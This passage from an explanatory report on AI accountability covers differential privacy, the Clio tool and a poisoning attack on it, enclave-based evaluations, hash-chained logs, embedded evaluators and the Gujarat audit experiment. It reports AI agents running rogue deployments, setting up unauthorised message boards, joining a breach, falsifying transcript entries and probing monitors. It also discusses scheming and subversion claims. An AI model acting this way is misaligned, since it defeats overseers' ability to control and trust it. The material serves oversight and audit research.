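|---|---|---|
| 212 | 209 to 215 | 182 to 242 |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | −27 to 33 |

A supervisor could easily work with 209 instead of 212, but it could learn almost nothing from a noisy count of 3. Repeating a question also weakens the protection. If the lender answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, the average of the answers would typically be off by only 0.14, so the lender has to limit the total number of answers.

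The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a British pilot that added up figures from two sites inside protected hardware, so neither site saw the other's numbers. The pilot then added noise to the total, with the privacy parameter *ε* set to 1, and hid any result below 5.

That order matters for a regulator. Suppose 200 lenders each wrongly refused four people. If each lender hid counts below 5, the supervisor would see none of the 800 refusals. If each published its count with noise, the total would typically be off by about 20. If protected hardware added the counts first and applied noise once, the total would typically be off by 1.4. But noise doesn't correct a false count, and it is designed to stop anyone from using the answer to settle Reyes's own case.

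### Summaries of conversations nobody reads

Counting also requires knowing what to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to find unexpected patterns in conversations with Claude. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar answers and drops groups with too few people or conversations. A model then writes a summary of each group, and a final check removes any summary that contains private information.

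In a test, Clio sorted 19,476 invented conversations into categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Anthropic also used the tool to find a network of automated accounts producing spam, a pattern that isn't visible in any single conversation.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that opened the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to outsiders. Researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each asked questions about roughly 250,000 conversations and saw only the resulting categories and their sizes. They could publish unflattering findings, but Anthropic kept the right to review the work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. Its staff redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories in each study.

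The researchers couldn't read the conversations, so they had trouble telling when a question had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says the company withheld the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading categories. It also warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one every time. A lender that asked "What income did the agent wrongly ignore?" would get thousands of reported mistakes, many of them imaginary, so the question needs to allow "none" as an answer. An auditor could also check the model's answers against 100 random files in a secure room. If 90 matched, the match rate across all the files would probably be between 84% and 96%.

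Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply one to detailed written summaries. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's results, and the team couldn't. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker who plants conversations can often get private facts about a target into the summaries. The researchers tested this on their own copy of the system, using invented medical chats.

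Anthropic considers this attack extremely difficult, since an outsider wouldn't know the question or the sampling dates, and the planted chats would have to be picked in random sampling and get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that researchers who run a study, or people they know, could have that information. Their point gets stronger as Anthropic admits more researchers. The Imperial College test doesn't address it, because Anthropic's threat model excluded such attackers.

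Reyes's application wouldn't have appeared in the pilot, which excluded business customers' data. The lender would have to run a similar tool itself or let the developer do so.

### Tests in which both sides keep their secrets

Auditors also have secrets to protect, especially their test questions, so Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside testing has to protect both parties.

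One way to do this is with a secure enclave, which Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes as a protected slice of a processor and its memory. A test would run roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that runs the test.
2. The chip issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program inside the enclave.
3. Each side checks the statement and then releases the key to its own encrypted material, the weights or the questions.
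4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports an early trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. It used GPT-2, an old public model, and public test data, so neither side had secrets to protect. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a test of one of Google's commercial models in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers.

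Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that hospitals can use a similar method to test medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on such evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

Both sides still have to trust the chip and whoever has physical control of it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secrets from Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a company that owns the data centre already has. Google's pilot ran in Google's own cloud, so a sceptic might prefer a third company's hardware. Cryptographic methods can avoid relying on a chip by keeping the data encrypted or split up throughout,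 but they are far slower for large models.

The auditor also can't use the enclave to check whether customers get the model that was tested. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested version with one of the version in use. The auditors in Google's pilot couldn't look inside the model, so their results have the usual limits of black-box tests.

### Logs that nobody can quietly change

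A file's fingerprint is a hash, a short number that a formula calculates from the file. A hash chain protects a log by calculating each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it, so a change to an early entry alters every later hash.

Take three numbers from the Reyes log: the score and the limit in hundredths, and the seconds for which employee u-305 had the file open. A toy formula adds each entry *e* to the previous hash *h*, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the remainder after division by 101, starting from zero:

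$$h_i = 37 \times (h_{i-1} + e_i) \bmod 101$$

| Entry | Number | Hash | Hash if someone changes the score to 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 62 | 72 | 18 |
| Limit | 60 | 36 | 58 |
| Seconds open | 38 | 11 | 17 |

Suppose the lender sends the last hash, 11, to the supervisor on the evening of 12 November. If the lender later raises the score to 0.66 to make the refusal look less marginal, the last hash becomes 17 and the supervisor can tell that something has changed. With this toy formula, the lender could hide the edit by also changing the 38 seconds to 16, which brings the last hash back to 11. Real systems use formulas such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to do this.

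The chain is useful only if somebody outside the lender holds the last hash. Otherwise the lender could change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. Even with an outside copy, the supervisor knows only that nobody has altered the log since the lender sent the hash. The lender could have entered a false score at 10:14, and an event that the software never recorded leaves no gap in the chain.

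The developer could help reveal missing entries by keeping its own chain of the responses it sent to the lender. If the developer's record contains r-8841 and the lender's doesn't, someone has left it out. Brundage and colleagues also propose random samples of logs and protected channels for whistleblowers. They include cryptographic logs in the highest of their four levels of assurance. That level is meant to withstand deliberate deception, and they consider it infeasible today.

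Hash chains can conflict with the right to erasure, since deleting M. Reyes's name from an entry would break the chain. The lender can avoid this by storing the text and a random number separately and putting only a hash of the two combined in the chain. It can then delete the text and the number without breaking the chain.

### Different access for different jobs

Most people who check a company don't need its most sensitive records. Gomez and colleagues propose that generalist internal auditors at AI developers see policies and governance documents, and that only technical specialists see weights or security incidents. They match four kinds of information to forms of access. The last column applies their scheme to Reyes's lender.

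| Information | Sensitivity | Recommended access | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Low to medium | Ordinary company systems | Who approved the agent |
| Procedural | Medium | Ordinary access with a confidentiality agreement and limits on handling documents | The lending policy |
| Operational | Medium to high | Controlled access, with rules for interviews and supervised review of messages | An interview with u-305 |
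| Technical | High | Secure room, limits on time and volume, monitoring of each session | The log and the trace |

OpenAI let the evaluator Apollo inspect the hidden reasoning traces of two models, o3 and o4-mini, for a set period and at a limited rate, according to Gomez and colleagues. A rate limit suits traces well because copying a model takes far more of them than auditing it does. Some evaluators negotiated wider access in 2026.

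Tiers can also hide a fault by splitting the evidence. Suppose the lending policy counts regular family support as income, but the agent leaves it out. A generalist who reads only the policy sees a sensible rule, and a specialist who reads only the trace sees correct arithmetic. Only someone who reads both will notice the error, so at least one person on an audit should be able to follow a single case through every tier.

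### Records that open after an event

Some records are too sensitive for routine inspection but essential after something goes wrong. A company can encrypt them and split the key so that no single party can open them. For example, if the key is 42, the company could choose the line *y* = 42 + 7*x*. The lender gets the value at *x* = 1, which is 49, the developer gets 56 and the supervisor gets 63. Any two of them can work out the line and find the key, but one value alone fits every possible key. Real systems use much larger numbers and a slightly different calculation. The method fails if two holders collude or if two lose their values.

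Airliners have worked in a similar way for decades. A cockpit voice recorder tapes the crew's conversation, and investigators listen to it after an accident. American law limits what happens next:

- The National Transportation Safety Board may not publish the recording. It publishes only the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident.
- People who sue can get more only if a judge reviews the material in private and finds that they need it for a fair trial. The judge must then restrict who may hear the recording.
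- The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't use the recording to fine airline pilots or take away their licences.

These limits make it easier for crews to accept a microphone in the cockpit. The closest equivalent for the lender would be a rule against using the 38 seconds to discipline u-305. A similar rule could stop a developer from training on traces that investigators have opened, which would reduce the pressure to make traces look good. But a ban on using the trace in legal claims would go too far, because Reyes may have no other evidence that the agent ignored the €400.

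Aviation also shows why the trigger has to work quickly. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. The voice recorder kept only the last two hours, and nobody switched it off before it recorded over the accident. Congress passed a law that May requiring 25-hour recorders. AI records last longer, but investigations are slower too. Gomez and colleagues say a rapid review after an incident usually takes six to eight weeks, so a developer that deletes records after 30 days would have none left by the time the review ended.

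It would make sense to have separate triggers for saving a record and for opening it. Any complaint, or a refusal that follows a monitoring alert like the one in Reyes's log, could automatically stop the record's deletion, since keeping one encrypted file costs little and exposes nobody. Opening the record could require a decision by a regulator or judge. If the same event were required for both, a definition as narrow as California's would let companies delete most of the evidence.

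It also matters who stores the sealed copy. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that keeps data for detecting misuse in cloud storage that the customer controls. This protects customers from the developer, but it leaves the data with the company that might later want to destroy it. A lender with such a system should store hashes of the files elsewhere.

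### Checking the refused loan

| Who asks | Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana Reyes | Would counting the €400 have changed the result? | A regulator has the lender rerun the file | Yes, the score falls to about 0.52 |
| M. Reyes | When did people open the record that names me, and why? | A search of the access log | Dates and reasons |
| Financial supervisor | How many refusals depended on ignoring family support? | A count with noise | About 212 |
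| Auditor | Does the agent treat men and women alike? | Secret test applications in an enclave | Two refusal rates |
| Developer | Do agents at other lenders ignore family support? | Automated summaries, with the lenders' permission | A category and its size |
| Court | Has anyone changed the log since 12 November? | Comparison with the supervisor's hash | Yes or no |

Everyone in the table can get an answer without reading the raw file, and most of them learn nothing about Reyes's clinic payments. But none of the answers explains why the agent left out the €400. Someone has to open the trace to find that out. An official could read its four lines in a secure room and tell Reyes the reason.

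## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An official could explain Dana Reyes's refusal by reading one reasoning trace in a secure room. Finding out whether a developer's models try to get around the company's controls takes far more work, because someone has to read thousands of traces, test unreleased models and see how the company's monitoring works in practice. In 2026 some developers began letting outsiders do parts of this work. An embedded evaluator is an auditor who works inside a developer with nearly as much access as an employee, although most outsiders who have done so thus far had much less.

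### Four companies over four weeks

In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluation group METR studied the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running on their own inside a company without any human knowing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers 16 February to 16 March.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' reasoning traces, and unpublished information, such as how the companies used those models themselves. METR looked at what harm the agents could do, why they might try and whether they would have the chance. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

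An ordinary customer account would not have been enough to reach that conclusion, which depends partly on what a company lets its own agents do and how closely it watches them. But readers can't check all of the evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence to release, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's announcement. METR states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

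The report was also slightly out of date when it appeared. OpenAI researchers later told METR that some of the company's models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months after the assessment ended. Those boards were central to the July breach of Hugging Face.

In March METR also tried a narrower, deeper assessment at Anthropic. One METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company didn't know about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a developer's internal systems. The result is good evidence that a capable outsider can find real faults quickly, though one person in three weeks could cover only part of the monitoring.

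### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. The first visit lasted two days and was supposed to be the only one, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail.

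The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour.

| What the investigators needed | What OpenAI provided | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' messages to each other | More than 70,000 messages and files | A small share sent through other channels |
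| What each agent did and why | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces | Small parts of most transcripts |
| The main model, for new tests | No access | Any way to repeat a decision under different conditions |
| Records from OpenAI's own systems | Datasets on request | The chance to search for records they didn't know about |

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution after the break-in, but it limited what the investigators could prove. An auditor can rerun Reyes's application with the €400 included, but METR could only read an agent's stated reason for joining the attack. It couldn't rerun the agent without that reason to see whether it would still have joined.

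The investigators also depended on OpenAI to choose the transcripts. On the first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. In its draft report, METR pointed out the gaps in this set, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To check the new set, METR took 100 random messages and looked in the set for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, METR would have had a much smaller set and couldn't have made this check.

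The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, or roughly 90. The examples METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR looked for subtler ones and found none, but noted that successful tampering might leave no sign. A hash chain wouldn't solve this problem, because the entries were already false when the agents wrote them. Investigators would need a second record from a system that the agents couldn't reach.

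The transcripts were also far too long for the investigators to read in full, as many ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read two million tokens, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take around 65 working years. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

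Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that it made mistakes the investigators took some time to notice. They saw no sign that it lied but weren't confident they would have caught a lie. Another company's model might have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's model process its raw traces.

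### What the inquiry left out

Several important questions were outside the agreement:

- How the behaviour arose in training
- Whether it was part of a wider pattern
- How well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- Whether OpenAI's planned fixes would prevent another breach
- What happened after 13 July, when agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems

The inquiry described one week in detail but gave much less help in judging whether something similar would happen again. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and limited the data to a single week. METR's account is more favourable to OpenAI but doesn't contradict that report. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. METR also praised the company for sharing more data when asked and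 called the exercise an excellent precedent.

### The September pledges

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Developers use models internally long before selling them, and the danger depends on the company's procedures as well as the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

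In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman then promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Neither pledge means much unless it's clear which employees' access the evaluator should have, since many employees of an AI company can't see its training data or its models' weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest a useful standard, which is that evaluators should have the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They also suggest that evaluators should get anything else they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, and that the developer should tell them the reason.

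More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls on developers to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. It also says evaluators should publish what kind of access they had, so that readers can tell a thorough search from a brief visit.

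### What OpenAI offered in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
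| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with access to a handful of models |
| Goodfire, a company that studies how models work inside | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Results mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The new evaluators have clearly better access than outside testers had in 2025, when OpenAI described giving testers early versions of its models and some test results, and giving several organisations direct access to reasoning traces. Depending on what each assessment needs, the new evaluators can also get source code, training data and monitoring records, and talk to the staff responsible. OpenAI recently worked with METR to stress-test its monitoring, and the two have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of it.

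The pilot still fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its staff can read raw traces, a selection of alignment tests and a large number of old transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, without the presumption in favour of access that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Transluce can appeal to executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

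Transluce will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The board's committee will get the full findings. If Transluce finds that the internal model deceives its users while the released ones don't, the public report will cover only the released ones. This is a serious gap because internal use was one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

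NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to invite them voluntarily, but reached the same conclusion about access. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that the programme met those commitments, so how far OpenAI has kept its word depends partly on whether one judges it by the accord or the pledge.

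Anthropic promised an ongoing arrangement, while OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce end after a set time. If Apollo's team leaves before OpenAI trains a new model, it can't examine that model. But when Charnock and colleagues reviewed the field in September, the only embedded work they could cite at Anthropic was still three weeks by one person in March. They recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

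### Testing one claim at a time

An evaluator with four months and a vague brief can easily write a long report that reaches no conclusions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove each one. The proposal concerns scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals the developer didn't intend.

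Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make confidently before continuing. "Subversion" here means a model's attempts to undermine the methods used to align and control it or its successors.

| Apollo's claim | What an evaluator would need in order to check it |
|---|---|
| Training didn't reward subversion | Training data, reward signals and intermediate versions from every stage |
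| Strong tests don't bring out subversion | The models themselves, and freedom to design new tests |
| Models never attempted subversion in internal use | Logs and traces of the company's own use |
| Monitoring would detect subversive reasoning | The monitors, and examples of subversion to try on them |

This design prevents a developer from using evidence for one claim to support another. For example, passing every test doesn't show that a model behaves well outside tests, because it might have learned in training to behave well only when it recognises a test. The design also shows readers what the evaluators couldn't check. Apollo's reports on OpenAI, for instance, will list the questions it couldn't assess.

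The third claim is very hard to verify because it contains the word "never". Suppose an evaluator reads *n* randomly chosen records of internal use and finds no attempts. If a share *p* of all records contained one, the probability of this result would be:

$$(1-p)^n$$

This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After reading 10,000 clean records, the evaluator can therefore say with reasonable confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 contain an attempt. A company with 10 million records could still have up to 3,000 attempts, even assuming that the evaluator would recognise every one. Because no realistic amount of reading could prove that attempts never happen, and one clear attempt would disprove it, a developer would do better to claim that attempts are rarer than some stated rate.

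### The dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo planned a far larger pilot than the earlier ones, with six people working for four months. That is about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face inquiry. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to cover all four claims, though under "scoped rules of access". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

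In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that OpenAI intended to give, and was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

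Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, sided with Apollo. It wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and wasn't enough to assess the claims in Apollo's brief.

Both accounts may be partly right, since Chen's word "initial" could mean that OpenAI planned to start small and add more. But in November the company had said that Apollo's access in the first stage alone would include released and unreleased models, versions from different points in training, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems had flagged. Access to one part of one model's training is hard to reconcile with that description.

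The narrower scope would also prevent Apollo Research from doing most of its assigned work. Its article on assessing training runs lists material that an assessment can examine, including intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and the developer's response to warning signs. With access to only one part of this material, Apollo might make a valuable discovery, such as a reward that encouraged subversion. But if it found nothing, it could say little about the rest of the training and nothing about how models behaved in internal use.

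Talks were still going on when the dispute became public, so OpenAI may yet widen the access. The public learned of the problem within three weeks because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions of its work. Without that right, readers might have seen only a reassuring report in the spring. The outcome also matters for regulation because, according to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight and offered outside evaluators instead, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models.

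### How much assurance an audit gives

Companies can describe both a two-day visit and a year of daily access as an "independent assessment". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to make the difference clear. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and look at risks across the whole company. The upper levels move towards continuous checking and, at the top, protection against deliberate deception.

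The Hugging Face inquiry fits best at the lowest level because METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical happened in the days before the first transcripts. The Apollo pilot, as OpenAI announced it, had some features of the second level because it covered training, testing and internal use. It would fall to the lowest level under the scope that Apollo described in December, even though the number of evaluators and the length of their stay hadn't changed.

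The levels measure how far an audit's conclusions can be trusted, not how favorable they are to the company. A company could get a damning result from a second-level audit or a clean one from a first-level audit, so a regulator or customer should ask for both the findings and the level.

### A few insiders or many outsiders?

Developers can't embed everyone who wants to check them, because each evaluator might leak secrets and takes up staff time. METR's investigators, for example, spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers during an emergency. Developers could instead give many more outsiders limited access, letting them query the model, see token probabilities and read a sample of traces.

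Which approach finds more depends on where the fault is. Suppose a model has a flaw that anyone could find with the right prompt, and each of 100 outside researchers has a 2% chance of trying it. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is:

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

An embedded team would have to be very good to match 100 outsiders at finding a flaw that can be detected from outside the company. But if the flaw is that nobody monitors the company's training runs, the 100 outsiders have almost no chance of finding it, while one evaluator with access to the monitoring system could find it in a morning. Adding outsiders also helps less if they all try the same things.

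Outsiders also have the advantage that the company doesn't set their questions. Blumenthal's office wrote that, after METR's inquiry, researchers discovered nearly 20,000 more posts, suggesting that the agents' operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. METR's report could not have covered everything outside its agreed dates, however careful the work was. Outsiders can also publish without the company's approval and repeat each other's tests, while few people will be able to repeat an embedded evaluator's work. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over publication in these arrangements.

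Embedded evaluators are useful mainly for questions that outsiders can't investigate, such as what training rewarded and what models do inside the company. Two teams should occasionally examine the same question so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Apollo and METR could do this with OpenAI's monitoring, which both plan to examine. When an embedded team finds a fault that also affects a released model, it could publish a test for the fault, unless the test would help attackers. Outsiders could then check whether the company has fixed the fault.

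The insiders' agenda also leaves out most of the people AI systems affect. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and Charnock and colleagues set similar priorities. None of the four evaluators is assigned to study how OpenAI's models treat loan applicants. If agents at 200 lenders were ignoring family support, a consumer group with a few thousand test applications would be much more likely to notice than anyone working inside the developer.

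## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

An evaluator can read every log and reasoning trace a company has and still publish a misleading report, because the company may have picked an evaluator it expected to be lenient, may pay the evaluator's fees, and may cut findings before publication. In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. Some of the best evidence on how this affects audit reports comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which tested a different arrangement at factories in western India.

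### How pressure gets into a report

The choice of auditor can bias a report even if every auditor is honest. Suppose Dana Reyes's lender wants to know what share of its agent's refusals are wrong, and the true figure is 10%. Five honest audit firms would make different judgement calls, such as whether to count a sister's regular transfers as income, so their results would scatter around 10% with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the lender can guess which firm would report the lowest figure and hires that one, the reported rate will average about 7.7%.

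Payment matters mainly because of the payments that might follow. Let *V* be the profit an auditor expects from a client's future business, and *q* the amount by which a harsh report raises the chance of losing it. Let *p* be the chance that someone exposes a softened report, and *L* the cost to the auditor if they do. Softening the report pays if:

$$qV > pL$$

With *V* = €250,000 and *q* = 0.4, a harsh report costs the auditor €100,000 on average. If exposure would cost €1 million, the auditor gains by softening the report unless the chance of exposure is at least 10%. That chance is probably much lower when nobody repeats the auditor's work. Auditors may not calculate any of this, but Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that people can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

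Individual auditors may also hope for a job with the client. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia reported in 2016 that credit analysts had inflated the ratings of companies that later hired them, but not those of other companies.

A company that can edit the auditor's report can remove a finding, or delay it until after a product launch, without having to influence the auditor. An auditor who expects the company to cut a passage may also leave it out of the draft, so there is no cut to disclose.

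### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Under the original system, the plant hired and paid the auditor.

The rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications and get a new certificate every two years, and limited them to 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors had presumably made up their readings.

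Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India*, a summary from the research network that the team belongs to, says that 240 plants stayed in the old system and 233 entered a new one, chosen at random. The new system had four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
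- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched these repeat checks.

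Towards the end of the experiment, the agencies also made unannounced checks at a sample of plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Readings that falsely showed a plant within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Many of the false readings in the old system were just below the legal limit, where they probably attracted less attention than suspiciously clean results would have. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

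The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence, though not from a randomized comparison, that pay for accuracy helped separately in the second year. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. In 2015, Gujarat began randomly assigning auditors to plants across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. Plants now pay a fixed price. J-PAL's account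 of the reform gives no later figures for false reports, so it doesn't show whether the statewide version works as well.

### Does the result apply to AI?

It should apply fairly well to ordinary decision systems. The difference between a lender's refusal rates for men and women is a number, like a pollution reading, and a second auditor can submit the same test applications and compare the results. There are thousands of lenders, and financial supervisors can punish them. A supervisor could assign auditors at random, pay them from a fee on all lenders and repeat a fifth of their tests.

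Audits of the most advanced models are harder for a second team to check. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model schemes and no legal limit to compare the result with, so two competent teams could honestly disagree. The second team would also need the same version of the model and the same records. METR had no copy of the main model behind the Hugging Face breach.

Random checks also deter less when there are few audits to check. If each report has a 20% chance of a repeat check, the chance of checking at least one of *k* false reports is:

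$$1 - 0.8^k$$

If a team in Gujarat falsified four of its 15 reports, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of the four was rechecked, but an evaluator that softened its only report on a developer would face a 20% chance of a recheck. There are so few reports on the leading developers that a public body could repeat the key tests in nearly all of them.

Some auditors in Gujarat apparently invented results, but there is no sign that AI evaluators do. A biased report on a leading developer would more likely have a narrow scope or a gentle conclusion, which repeating the measurements might not reveal. The same reforms therefore can't be expected to cut false reports by 80%. Making reports more honest would also achieve less where no authority acts on them, as in most of the United States. The EU's AI Office can at least fine a developer.

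### What finance has tried

In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. The year before, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of that for work other than the audit. Congress responded to the collapse with a law that restricted such work and set up a body to inspect auditors, but companies continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

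Three former heads of the SEC, the US securities regulator, unsuccessfully asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly. The EU later introduced such a rule, generally with a ten-year limit. Gujarat's old system already had a three-year limit, which suggests that rotation does little by itself. An auditor who has to leave one client still wants future clients to hear that it is easy to work with.

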